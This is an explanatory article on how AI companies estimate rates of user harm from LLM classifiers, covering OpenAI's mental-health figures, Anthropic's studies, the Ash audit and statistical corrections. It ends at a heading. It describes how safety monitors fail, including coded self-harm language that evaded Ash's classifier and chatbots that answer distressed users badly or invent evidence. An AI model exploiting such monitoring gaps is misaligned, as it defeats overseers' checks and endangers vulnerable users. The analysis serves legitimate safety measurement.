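# Measuring harm from deployed AI with language-model classifiers alone: how valid are the numbers?

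## How AI companies count harm in users' conversations

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from large amounts of text and generate text in reply to users. ChatGPT alone had 1.2 billion users in October 2026, according to OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*. Some people talk to chatbots while suicidal, delusional or badly isolated, and some of the replies may make matters worse. AI companies estimate how often these things happen by having a language model label conversations and then counting the labels. The result is a percentage, such as the share of weekly users who show possible signs of psychosis.

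An *LLM classifier* is a language model that uses a written definition to assign a conversation or message to a category. The *monitored model* is the deployed chatbot whose conversations the classifier labels. Often no person reads the conversations behind a published percentage, and where people have checked some, they may have checked only a small sample or a different set of conversations. How far to trust the percentage depends on each step used to produce it from the conversations.

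### From a written definition to a published rate

Companies start by defining the categories they want to count. Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) is an unusually complete public example because it reproduces the company's prompts word for word. The category "companionship" covers interactions in which "the user seeks friendship, social support, alleviation of loneliness" or emotional connection from the assistant. A request for help writing a comforting message to someone else counts as "other". Anthropic revised the definitions after pilot runs on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. It merged psychotherapy with counselling because the labels overlapped, and it excluded requests for content such as advertisements for coaching businesses. Such revisions change the measured percentage even when users' behavior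 stays the same.

Next comes the traffic. Anthropic drew 4,459,238 conversations at random from the free and Pro tiers of Claude.ai over thirteen days in April 2025. For a category that covers one conversation in a thousand, chance alone would move a count from a sample that size by about three per cent, so nearly all of the uncertainty sits in the labels. (And in what the sample omits. The pipeline ignored files and attachments, for instance.)

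A screening step then discards conversations that are plainly irrelevant. In the 2025 study, the screen was a yes-or-no question about whether the user mainly wanted content written, and the same small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, answered both this question and the later ones. A less expensive design, which Anthropic used in its later study of 1.5 million Claude conversations, screens with a cheap model and sends the remaining conversations to a stronger one. If the cheap model costs 1 unit per conversation, the stronger one costs 20, and the screen passes 5% of conversations, the average cost is 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 2 units per conversation, compared with 20 for the stronger model alone. However, the stronger model cannot detect cases that the screen discards. If the screen keeps 90% of true cases and the stronger model identifies 90% of those, the count includes only 81% of true cases.

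To classify a conversation, the model receives the transcript, a question and a list of possible answers. Anthropic lists the answers in random order, instructs the model to "assume neither good nor bad faith", and accepts only the label as output. This keeps the output short but leaves no explanation to inspect if a label looks odd.

The count also depends on how much text the classifier gets. Companies can save money by truncating long conversations, but they may cut the part that shows harm. Some danger is visible only across several conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes how a later request can look harmless to anyone who has not seen the earlier one. A classifier that receives one conversation at a time can't detect that pattern.

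The last step is to divide the number of flagged items by the total number of items. The items can be messages, conversations or users, and the same week of traffic gives a different percentage for each.

### Why companies leave the reading to a model

In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues give Anthropic's reasons for not relying on staff to read users' conversations. Users share sensitive personal and business information with chatbots, and having staff read it intrudes on their privacy. The reading is repetitive and can distress the people who do it. Users also send millions of messages a day, far too many for staff to read. The paper adds that companies have a commercial reason to publish little, because usage data could tell competitors about their customers.

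At two minutes per conversation, one person would need about 74 working years to read Anthropic's April 2025 sample. Tamkin and colleagues put the cost of running their system over 100,000 conversations at $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each.

That system, Clio, groups similar conversations as well as counting them. A model first extracts "facets" from each conversation, such as its topic or language. Clio turns one of these facets into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together, and groups nearby conversations into clusters. A model then writes a title and summary for each cluster and arranges the clusters in a hierarchy that analysts can browse. Clio is designed to remove private details at every stage, and it discards any cluster that comes from too few accounts. Anthropic built Clio to find uses and abuses that nobody had thought to look for, and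 the design suits that purpose. Anthropic tested it largely on synthetic chats. The minimum cluster size is a drawback for studying rare harms, because it hides patterns that involve only a handful of people.

*Technical approach for classifying human-AI interactions at scale* describes how Microsoft's Semantic Telemetry project runs LLM classifiers over hundreds of millions of sampled, anonymised Bing Chat conversations each week. The classifiers label topic, user expertise and satisfaction, not harm. The engineers also discuss their trade-offs. They favoured models such as GPT-4o mini in part because their rate limit let them process 25 times as much text per minute with it as with GPT-4, and they tried classifying ten conversations in a single request to improve efficiency further.

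Companies employ some human readers. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that is assigned to review millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing material.

A check on a classifier can start with people reading a few hundred conversations, so volume and cost are weak reasons to skip it, though they are good reasons not to read everything. Privacy is a more serious obstacle because it applies even to a small sample. Anthropic dealt with this by checking its labels on conversations that users had opted in to share.

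### OpenAI's figures of October 2025

Probably the most consequential numbers of this kind appeared on 27 October 2025, in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). OpenAI had updated GPT-5, ChatGPT's default model, and reported on three areas:

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
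| Share of messages | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in non-compliant responses, live traffic, against the August 2025 GPT-5 | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in undesired responses, clinicians' ratings, against the older GPT-4o | 39% (n = 677) | 52% (n = 630) | 42% (n = 507) |
| Compliant responses on hard automated tests, August GPT-5 to updated GPT-5 | 27% to 92% | 77% to 91% | 50% to 97% |

The first two rows describe users. The 0.07% covers "possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania". The first 0.15% covers conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and the second covers potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The categories overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice. The suicide figure for messages has a broader definition than the one for users, because it also includes implicit indicators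 and suicidal ideation.

The other rows describe the chatbot's responses. A "non-compliant" response is one that does not fully comply with the behaviour OpenAI wants, as defined in its internal guides, which it calls taxonomies. For live traffic, OpenAI published the percentage reduction in non-compliant responses but not the rate before or after. A 65% reduction could mean a fall from 20% to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%.

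More than 170 clinicians contributed to this project by writing ideal answers, analysing and rating responses, or advising, and outside experts reviewed the definitions. Psychiatrists and psychologists rated more than 1,800 model responses, which matches the total of the three samples in the table (677 + 630 + 507 = 1,814), and they agreed with one another 71–77% of the time. They rated how well a model had replied in a difficult conversation, which does not test whether the detection system had found the right 0.07% of users.

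OpenAI gives no error rates for that detection system and does not say what kind of system it is, so the prevalence figures may come from an LLM classifier, a smaller trained model or a mixture. The automated tests did use language models to grade responses, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the same day. The addendum also warns that error rates on these tests do not represent average traffic, because OpenAI built the tests around cases its models had been getting wrong.

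OpenAI does not explain how it gets from flagged messages to a share of users, and that step may also add error. Suppose one flagged message is enough to count a user, the average user sends 20 messages a week, and the system wrongly flags one message in 100,000. Those mistakes would make up a tenth of the 0.01% figure for messages. But if each fell on a different person, 0.02% of users would be counted by mistake, which is more than a quarter of the 0.07% figure for users. These inputs are invented, and the example shows only that a user-level figure can be much less accurate than the message-level figure it is based on.

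OpenAI called the numbers an initial analysis, said that they "may change materially", and noted that with events this rare, even small differences in method can have a significant impact. Much of this caution did not reach readers. The newsletter Platformer multiplied 0.07% by 800 million weekly users and got 560,000 people "showing signs of psychosis" or mania, leaving out OpenAI's qualifier "possible".

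Later documents report whether harm rose or fell, but seldom how common it was. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (November 2025) reports live measurements from A/B tests, in which different users get different versions of a model, but it describes the error bars as wide and gives no rates. On emotional reliance, GPT-5.1 Thinking scored slightly below its predecessor on the hard offline test (0.785 against 0.812) but did better in live traffic, with high statistical confidence. OpenAI explains that the offline cases are close to a worst case and are typically very long conversations seeded with bad behaviour from past models. A score on such a test therefore cannot substitute for a real-world rate, and the two can even move in opposite directions.

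OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published in February, reports more than 900 million weekly users but no new prevalence rates. Multiplying the earlier rate of 0.07% by 900 million gives 630,000 people, but this assumes that the rate stayed the same as the user base grew. OpenAI's May post on context reports that safe responses improved by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm and by 16% in those about harm to others, based on internal tests of challenging cases. The figures on teenagers that OpenAI released in October concern time spent, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). Teens averaged under 15 minutes a day, and fewer than 2% used the chatbot for more than three hours at a stretch.

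### The basic measures, worked on 600 conversations

In a footnote to the October 2025 post, OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease and describes a trade-off between catching more true cases and raising fewer false alarms, but it gives no numbers for either. A much smaller company has published such numbers for its own product, and they can serve as a worked example.

Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, studied Ash, a mental-health chatbot from Slingshot AI, where several of them work. An LLM classifier, which they call a judge, went over each conversation four times, looking for suicidal thoughts or self-injury. A conversation counted as flagged if at least three of the four runs flagged it. Clinicians then read 600 conversations drawn at random from the same traffic, under blinded conditions:

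| | Clinicians found risk | Clinicians found none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier flagged | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Classifier did not flag | 0 | 589 | 589 |
| Total | 6 | 594 | 600 |

*Prevalence* is the true share of cases, here 6 of 600, or 1.0%, if the clinicians are right. *Sensitivity* (or recall) is the share of true cases that the classifier flags (6 of 6, or 100%). *Specificity* is the share of non-cases that it does not flag (589 of 594, or 99.2%). *Precision*, also called positive predictive value in medicine, is the share of flagged items that are true cases (6 of 11, or 54.5%).

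A company that only counts labels sees none of these, only the *apparent prevalence*, which is the share of conversations the classifier flagged. Here that was 11 of 600, or 1.8%, almost double what the clinicians found, even though the classifier was right about 595 of the 600 conversations. Stamatis and colleagues deliberately chose a cautious setting because clinicians would read the flagged conversations. A few false alarms do no harm in that use, but they would nearly double a published rate.

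The table leaves out two further properties. One is *reliability*, the degree to which repeated measurements of the same thing agree, whether or not they are right. In Ash's four runs on 10,000 conversations from September 2025, the classifier flagged 576 conversations at least once, but it flagged 231 of those in only one run and another 87 in only two. The three-out-of-four rule would therefore have excluded more than half of the conversations that drew any flag. When Microsoft engineers had a model classify conversations ten at a time, 15–20% of the subject labels changed between repeated runs of the same prompt. Even a perfectly reliable classifier can return the same wrong label every time.

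*Construct validity* is the degree to which a measurement captures the thing one wants to measure (the *construct*) and nothing else. The 600 conversations show how it differs from accuracy. The clinicians looked for talk of suicide or self-injury, and in all six cases they found, Ash had given the user crisis resources. The 1.0% therefore measures how often distressed people come to Ash. Even a flawless classifier for suicidal talk would not show whether Ash harmed or helped any of them.

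### How much human checking stands behind a number

An *unchecked classifier* is one whose labels nobody has compared with human labels on a sample of the conversations being measured. Published studies range from using no human labels to having people label a proper random sample, and readers can easily overestimate the checks in between.

Microsoft's account of Semantic Telemetry mentions no human labels. To replace an expensive classifier with a cheaper one, the engineers train the cheaper one on "golden classifications" from the original LLM classifier. When a new model version arrives, they compare the overall distribution of its labels with a known baseline, but two models can agree on how many conversations belong to a category and disagree on which ones. Microsoft grants that a shift in the distribution may mean the newer model is more accurate. It is hard to see how the engineers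 could tell an improvement from a fault without people reading some of the conversations. As far as outsiders can tell, OpenAI's prevalence figures also rely little, if at all, on human labels.

The 2025 study of emotional use went further and compared Claude's labels with those of human raters, though on conversations from a different population. Three raters first labelled 11 conversations and settled their disagreements, then labelled 100 in total on their own. Claude's labels matched theirs 93.9% of the time on the content-writing screen, 89.8% on whether Claude had pushed back against the user, and 84.3% on the type of emotional conversation. All of these conversations came from users who had opted in to share data, for example by sending feedback or reporting a bug, and they may well talk to Claude differently from people who use it for company. A sample of 100 is also too small to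 test rare categories. If a category covers one conversation in a hundred, the sample will contain about one example, and a classifier that never used the label would still agree with the raters 99% of the time. The check is tolerable for broad categories such as those in Anthropic's study, but it would provide almost no evidence about a classifier's accuracy on a category as small as OpenAI's.

In a third arrangement, people read only the conversations that the classifier flags. In the main audit of Ash, an LLM judge reviewed 20,000 conversations. Clinicians then read the 344 flagged conversations that the product's own safety system had not already caught, and confirmed suicidal thoughts or self-injury in 80. In September, when a conversation went to the clinicians if the judge flagged it in at least one of four runs, they confirmed 45 of 276. In December, when it took three, they confirmed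 35 of 68. This kind of review shows how many flags are false and how much that depends on the threshold, but it cannot find cases the classifier missed, because nobody reads the unflagged conversations.

Stamatis and colleagues evidently saw the gap and used the 600 random conversations to address it. Of the four arrangements, only a random sample of the measured traffic puts a number in every cell of the table. However, the sample contained only six true cases. The classifier caught all six, but the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 54.1% to 100%, so it could be missing nearly half of all cases. Ash is also a mental-health product, where the topic is comparatively common. At OpenAI's rate of 0.01% of messages, 600 random messages would most likely contain no case of psychosis or mania.

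### The argument behind the headline

A reader who comes away from such figures believing that harm stands at X% and has fallen by Y% has accepted an argument with four premises:

1. Labelling errors are too few to distort the rate.
2. The category that the classifier applies is the harm.
3. The number means the same thing from one date to the next.
4. The classifier's errors do not depend on the monitored model's errors.

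Therefore harm stands at X% and fell by Y%.

No company states the argument this simply. In OpenAI's post, X and Y are different quantities, since the 0.07% and the 0.15% describe the state users are in, while the 65–80% describes how the chatbot behaves. But a journalist, a regulator or a worried parent wants to know the simple version, and each of its premises can be false even if the others are true.

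The two halves of the conclusion also depend on the premises differently. If a classifier missed half of all cases, in every kind of conversation and at every date, and never raised a false alarm, it would get the level X wrong by a factor of two but the trend Y exactly right. Trends are therefore often safer than levels, provided that the third premise holds, and there is already some reason to doubt that it does. OpenAI's October 2025 addendum gave the August version of GPT-5 a score of 0.507 for emotional reliance, while its November card gave the same model 0.688 on the test of the same name. The October test had more than a thousand conversations, so chance is a poor explanation for a gap that size, and either the test or its grader had probably changed. OpenAI had warned that the new tests might evolve. These scores come from a laboratory test and are not live rates, but a company can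 also revise the definitions and classifiers behind a live rate.

The fourth premise is the least familiar. OpenAI uses its taxonomies both to teach the model how to respond and to track how well it does so, and in the 2025 study of emotional use, one Claude model labelled users' conversations with other Claude models. If the chatbot and the classifier miss the same signs, the chatbot replies badly in the same conversations that the classifier fails to flag, and the worst cases drop out of the count. Stamatis and colleagues describe an Ash user who had invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, in which red meant "about to do it". When the user wrote only in the code, Ash's safety classifier did not trigger. If the chatbot had also failed to understand the code, it would have carried on as if nothing were wrong, and the conversation would not have been counted.

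## Classification errors when harm is rare

A classifier that labels 99.9% of harmless conversations correctly is accurate enough to measure a common category. But when fewer than one user in a thousand belongs to the category, false positives can outnumber the true cases. Labelling errors are then numerous enough to distort the rate, even though the classifier is almost always right.

### How errors add up to a reported rate

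If 700 of a million users truly belong to a category, the true rate is 0.07%, the same share as in OpenAI's figure for psychosis and mania. A classifier with a sensitivity of 90% flags 630 of them. If its specificity is 99.9%, it also flags 0.1% of the other 999,300 users, or about 999 people. A company that counted all 1,629 flags would report 0.163%, more than twice the true rate. The classifier's precision is 630 out of 1,629, or 39%.

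The same addition works for any classifier. Each flag falls either on a true case or on a non-case, so

apparent prevalence = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence).

The false-positive rate (1 − specificity) causes most of the error when cases are rare, because it applies to nearly everyone, whereas sensitivity applies only to the few true cases. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates this error for LLM labels in content moderation. As a share of the true prevalence, the overstatement is roughly the false-positive rate divided by the prevalence, minus the share of cases missed. In the example, 0.1/0.07 − 0.1 is about 1.33, so the reported rate is about 133% too high. Halving the false-positive rate would reduce the overstatement to about 61%, but halving the share of missed cases would raise it to about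 138%, because the classifier would catch more true cases while producing the same number of false alarms.

### Working back to the true rate

Anyone who knows both error rates can undo the distortion. Collecting the terms that contain the prevalence, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) does, gives

apparent prevalence = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × prevalence + (1 − specificity),

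and solving for the prevalence gives

prevalence = (apparent prevalence + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978. Epidemiologists have long used it for imperfect medical tests, and researchers now apply it to *LLM-as-judge*, the use of a language model to score an AI system's outputs. In the example, it turns 0.163% back into 0.07%.

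Without the error rates, the formula has no single answer. Each row of this table would produce a reported rate of 0.07%:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | True prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| any | 99.93% | zero |
| 80% | 99.95% | 0.025% |
| 90% | 99.993% | 0.07% |
| 50% | 100% | 0.14% |
| 10% | 100% | 0.7% |

Statisticians call the true prevalence in such a case *not identified*, meaning that many values fit the data and more data of the same kind would not narrow them down. OpenAI published neither error rate, so a reader cannot tell which row applies. With 800 million weekly users, the rows range from zero to 5.6 million people.

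A confidence interval shows how much the share of flags would vary from one sample to another, but it doesn't account for classification errors. If a classifier flags 0.07% of a random sample of a million users, the 95% interval runs from 0.065% to 0.075%, but the true rate could still be 0.025% or 0.14%.

The reported rate sets a minimum for specificity. False alarms can't exceed the total number of flags, so if 0.07% is the raw share of users flagged, the false-positive rate is at most about 0.07% and specificity is at least about 99.93%. The rate sets no such minimum for sensitivity, and a classifier can easily keep false alarms very low by flagging only the most blatant cases. A very low published rate is therefore a reason to worry about missed cases at least as much as about false alarms. In the extreme case, which *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes for ordering agents, an automated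 check reports no failures at all, so the correction has no flags to use.

Estimating the error rates helps only if the estimates are precise. In the 600 conversations from Ash that clinicians read, the classifier wrongly flagged 5 of 594 non-cases, or 0.84%. That result is compatible with a true false-positive rate of about 0.3% to 2.0%. If the classifier flagged 1.8% of the next batch of conversations, the corrected prevalence could be between zero and about 1.5%, even with perfect sensitivity. The range is wide because the formula subtracts the false-positive rate from the apparent prevalence, and when the two are close, a small error in either one causes a large relative error in the result.

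Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, concentrates on the formula's denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, a standard measure of test quality known as Youden's J. As J shrinks, the corrected estimate becomes unstable, and Fiedler cites epidemiological work by Greiner (2003) showing that it can have a larger average error than the raw figure. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a confidence interval for the corrected estimate, which uses error rates measured on a human-labelled sample. For rare harms this interval may be very wide, but it would at least reflect how much the company knows.

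### What studies of suicide and self-harm found

Researchers who try to predict suicide have struggled with rare events for decades. *Developing a risk prediction model for death at first suicide attempt* describes an older review of models from five countries. Most of the models had an overall accuracy of at least 80%, but most had a precision of 1% or less. Fanshawe and Fazel (2021), in *The ‘double whammy’ of low prevalence in clinical risk prediction*, cite another review, which judged all 35 of the prediction studies it assessed to be at high risk of bias or insufficiently accurate.

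Machine learning has done little to change this. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, pooled 53 studies covering 35 million records. Sensitivity ranged from 45% to 82%, specificity from 91% to 95%, and precision from 6% to 17%. They also calculated the precision of an algorithm that is ten times as likely to flag a future case as a non-case. Among people discharged from hospital after self-harm, 16% of whom harm themselves again within a year, 66% of its flags would be right. For suicide in the general population, where the yearly rate is 0.01%, 0.1% of its flags would be right.

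Many studies select about as many cases as non-cases, which fixes the prevalence near 50% and makes precision look better than it would be where harm is rare. Two of the studies that Spittal and colleagues tabulate show how large this effect is. Cansel (2023) compared people who had attempted suicide with healthy controls, 218 people in all, and 45% of them were cases. Coley (2021) followed 530,639 American patients, of whom 0.7% harmed themselves. Both algorithms were about 6.2 times as likely to flag a case as a non-case, but precision was 83.5% in Cansel's study and 4.0% in Coley's.

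A tool with low precision can still be useful for care. *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization using transformer based models* used a transformer, the type of neural network behind LLMs, to rank patients by risk. Of the 5% it ranked highest, only 0.19% died by suicide within seven days of discharge and 1.6% within 180 days, but this group included more than 40% of the patients who died by suicide in each period. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* cites an economic evaluation that found safety planning and telephone calls were worth their cost at a precision of just 0.8% for suicide attempts. At that precision, a clinic makes 124 unnecessary calls for each useful one, which can still be worthwhile, but a published count with the same precision would consist almost entirely of false positives.

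Predicting a death is also much harder than recognising talk of suicide in a text, so LLM classifiers ought to do better than these algorithms, and often they do. *Longitudinal symptom severity tracking in vagus nerve stimulation patients* reports that a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.3 caught every mention of suicidal thoughts in one set of clinical notes. Results are worse when the classifier has to make finer distinctions. In *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings*, an LLM was close to guessing when identifying people whom experts had rated at moderate risk of suicide, and it found only 62% of those rated at high risk.

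*Detecting Pediatric Emergency Service Use for Suicide and Self-Harm* (Edgcomb, 2026) had an unusually thorough standard of comparison, because human reviewers had labelled all 3,828 emergency visits in the study. A classifier that used only Llama's scores for the clinical notes reached an AUROC of 0.962, which means that a randomly chosen case would get a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case about 96% of the time. AUROC does not depend on prevalence, so it is useful for comparing classifiers, but precision can't be calculated from it alone. In this sample 46% of the visits were true cases, a prevalence that few chatbot companies will ever see in a category of harm.

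The study closest to a company's situation is *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* (Bloom, Treves and colleagues, 2026), which collected what young people typed in their phone apps. Trained raters labelled all 171,468 entries from 22 participants and found that 749, or 0.44%, related to suicide. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model that Microsoft has also used to classify chatbot conversations, had a sensitivity of 86% and a precision of 36%, so it must have flagged roughly 1,790 entries, or 1.04% of the total. A company that counted the flagged entries would have reported 2.4 times the true rate, even though the model's specificity works out at about 99.3%.

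If the same error rates applied at a true prevalence of 0.07%, the model's estimate would be 0.73%, about ten times too high. This is only a rough guide, because error rates differ between groups of users. But Bloom and colleagues saw a similar decline in accuracy with a word list they built for teenage slang. Its F1 score (a combined measure of precision and sensitivity) fell from 0.68 to 0.40 on younger, less troubled participants, whose rate of suicide-related entries was only 0.06%.

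GPT-4o mini is an old model, and current ones probably raise fewer false alarms, but they need to raise far fewer. For 90% of flags to be right at a prevalence of 0.07% and a sensitivity of 90%, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.007%, almost a hundred times lower than GPT-4o mini's. To show that a classifier is this good, people would have to read around 43,000 non-cases without finding one false alarm.

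### Why a high score on a small or synthetic test does not carry over

An excellent test score can mean little when harm is rare. One example is ASTRA, a monitor for mental-health chatbots, which sends each conversation to GPT-5-Chat with a prompt describing eight risk behaviours, four by the user and four by the AI therapist. Szoke (2026), in *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring*, tested it on 100 conversations that three clinicians had written for the purpose. Two people rated every conversation independently, and a third settled their disagreements.

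ASTRA made no mistakes in identifying users' talk of self-harm. About a fifth of the conversations contained such talk, leaving about 79 without it, so the 95% confidence interval for specificity runs from 95% to 100%. The perfect score is consistent with both ends of that range. If prevalence were 0.07% and sensitivity were perfect, all flags would be correct at a specificity of 100%, but at 95% only 1.4% would be correct and the reported rate would be 5.07%.

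ASTRA was worse at detecting bad replies from the chatbot than at detecting distressed users. It caught 74% of the conversations in which the AI therapist responded badly to talk of self-harm, and 68% of those in which it was rude or otherwise inappropriate. High accuracy in detecting distressed users therefore doesn't show that a classifier will detect bad replies accurately.

Such scores don't transfer, partly because of prevalence and partly because the non-cases differ. Bloom and colleagues found teenagers using the vocabulary of suicide about video games, dead celebrities and missed buses. Real traffic contains far more of these near misses than 79 harmless conversations can include. Clinicians who write a conversation to illustrate a risk may also make it easier to recognise than real users do, although half of the risk behaviours in Szoke's set were meant to be subtle. Szoke chose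 synthetic conversations partly because real cases are so rare that finding enough would require people to read a great many confidential conversations. Szoke also warns against treating the results as evidence that ASTRA is ready for use.

### What people miss when they read only the flags

Reviewers who read only the flagged items, as clinicians did in the main audit of Ash, can measure the classifier's precision but not its sensitivity. This introduces *verification bias*, the distortion that arises when the classifier's labels determine which items people check.

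Bloom and colleagues had people read only flagged entries in one part of their study and every entry in a smaller sample. In the first part, which covered one group of teenagers, staff read the 8,247 entries that the word list had flagged and confirmed 4,399 of them, or 53%, as suicide-related. Confirmed flags give a useful minimum for the true number of such entries, but they don't give the total or a maximum. If the list caught 86% of them, there were about 5,100, and if it caught half, there were about 8,800. The researchers could estimate the list's sensitivity at 86% only because raters had labelled every entry in the smaller sample.

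A company that tracks only precision can also mistake a stricter classifier for a better one. When Ash's threshold rose between September and December, the share of flags that clinicians confirmed roughly tripled, but the number of confirmed cases fell. The drop could mean that fewer users were in danger or that the classifier missed more of them.

Verification bias can also enter through the *gold set*, the sample that trusted people label to measure a classifier's errors. Kormilitzin, Joyce and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Self-Harm in Electronic Mental Health Records*, tested whether Google's Gemma 3 could find acts of self-harm in the notes of an English mental-health trust. They had too many notes to read, so a small version of Gemma first picked out 11,655 that might mention self-harm, and experts annotated 1,352 of those. On the annotated notes held back for testing, a larger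 Gemma model reached a precision and a sensitivity of about 92%.

But the experts never saw the notes that the small model had passed over. If the small model caught 80% of all self-harm notes (an invented figure), and the larger model would have missed the other 20%, the larger model's true sensitivity would be about 74%. The effect on false alarms is harder to estimate. Kormilitzin and colleagues warn that precision may be lower in routine use, where self-harm is much less common. However, the first step removed many easy notes, such as administrative ones, so the false-positive rate across all notes might be lower than in the test.

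### How the wording of the question can raise false alarms

Prosser and Edwards (2024), in *Not Everything Is Online Grooming*, gave six language models eight real conversations, none of which involved grooming. Some were innocuous and others sexually explicit. They varied the question and repeated each prompt ten times, which produced 3,840 answers, half identifying risks and half giving advice. For identification, they asked either whether a participant was at risk or whether the participant was at risk of online grooming. The scoring scale ran from +2, for finding no grooming and explaining why, to −2, for definitely finding grooming and giving harmful reasons.

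Naming grooming made the answers worse overall. For one conversation between two teenagers, Llama 2's average score fell from 2 to −1.8. Some models' answers included made-up quotations as support for their findings. Claude 3 Opus's answer treated a girl's taste for Justin Bieber's music as a sign of someone "highly oriented towards seeking male approval".

All of these models are long out of date, and a test set with no real grooming in it can't show how many true cases they would have caught. The finding still matters because an LLM classifier's prompt also has to name its category. Newer models still read too much into texts. Kormilitzin and colleagues found that Gemma 3 sometimes mistook the standard wording of a risk assessment for a record of actual self-harm, and GPT-4o mini had trouble telling teenagers' exaggerations from serious statements. Neither study varied the wording of the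 question to see whether it caused these errors, but a company could easily do so by running two versions of its prompt over the same conversations.

### Whether errors cancel and trends survive

A classifier's false alarms and missed cases can cancel out, but for a given pair of error rates they do so at only one prevalence. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%, that prevalence is about 1%. The classifier overstates the rate of harm below that point and understates it above. The studies fit this pattern. On teenagers' phones, where 0.44% of entries were cases, GPT-4o mini raised about 1,150 false alarms and missed about 105 cases. In ASTRA's test, where risk behaviours were common, 16 of the 100 conversations contained at least one missed behaviour and only 7 contained at least one false alarm. There is no reason to expect a harm's actual rate to fall where the errors cancel,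 and if it did, they would stop cancelling once the rate changed.

False positives distort proportional changes in the reported rate as well as its level, so relying on the trend does not avoid the problem. Suppose a classifier has perfect sensitivity and a constant false-positive rate of 0.05%, and the true rate of harm falls from 0.10% to 0.02%. The reported rate falls from 0.15% to 0.07%. Harm has fallen by 80%, but the company reports a fall of 53%, because both reported rates include about 0.05 percentage points of false positives. If harm instead rose fivefold, from 0.02% to 0.10%, the reported rate would only about double.

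The drop of 0.08 percentage points is correct in this example. If the error rates stay constant, the change in the reported rate equals the true change multiplied by Youden's J, which is very close to 1 here. Missed cases, unlike false alarms, leave the percentage change intact but shrink the change in points. Companies would therefore do well to publish the rates before and after as well as the percentage change. If OpenAI's counts for live traffic included a constant number of false alarms, the real improvement was larger than the 65% it reported for two of its three areas.

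All of this assumes that the error rates stay the same, but they may change when the chatbot does. Suppose a new version writes longer and more emotional replies, which raises the false-positive rate from 0.05% to 0.10%. A true fall in harm from 0.10% to 0.06% would then appear as a rise from 0.15% to 0.16%. Fiedler found this kind of reversal in real data, using two small models' answers to exam questions. In mathematics, one of the LLM judges marked both models' answers about equally well, with a J of 0.64 for one model and 0.67 for the other. In biology, its J was 0.18 for one and 0.53 for the other. When Fiedler corrected the biology results with error rates measured on only one of the models, an estimate was negative with high confidence although the true difference was positive. A company comparing two versions of a chatbot would have to measure its classifier's error rates separately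 on each version's conversations to rule out such a reversal.

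## When the classifier's category is not the harm itself

Correcting a rate for false alarms and missed cases gives the share of conversations that fit a written definition, but better error rates don't help show whether that definition describes harm. For Ash, even a perfect count of suicidal talk would not have shown whether the chatbot harmed anyone.

*Construct mismatch* is a gap between the category a classifier applies and what readers take the resulting number to measure. Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, call an instrument valid if it "meaningfully measures what stakeholders think it measures". By that standard, the same rate may be valid for the engineers who wrote the category and invalid for a newspaper's readers. Harvey and colleagues interviewed 12 people who evaluate LLM-based systems.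 One had examined a dataset for measuring gender bias in hate-speech detectors and found that many of its samples merely contained gendered keywords.

### Four kinds of mismatch

A category can leave out part of the harm. OpenAI's user-level figure for suicide covers explicit indicators of planning or intent, so it would probably omit someone who asks how to rehome a dog and close a bank account but never mentions dying. None of OpenAI's three categories covers a user who doesn't see a doctor about chest pain because the chatbot advised against it.

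The classifier's category can also include harmless material, such as a student's essay on suicide among farmers or a widow's account of her husband's death. A person in crisis adds the same amount to the count whether the chatbot persuades them to call a friend or fails them.

Sometimes no single message or chat contains the harm, so a classifier that labels them one at a time can miss it. For example, a user might ask a chatbot every night whether his wife is lying to him. Each reply might be sensible, but after four months he has stopped talking to her and to most of his friends.

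Finally, a category may measure whether a reply complies with company policy instead of how it affects the user. The 65% reductions OpenAI reported, for example, are in replies that fall short of its own guides. A chatbot can follow a guide by offering a crisis line to a user who has already called it twice that week and now closes the app, while another might break the guide by leaving out the number but keep the user talking until her sister gets home.

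Careful wording narrows these gaps but does not close them. OpenAI writes of "possible signs", and Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations counts the potential for disempowerment rather than actual disempowerment.

### Fiction, calm users and grateful users

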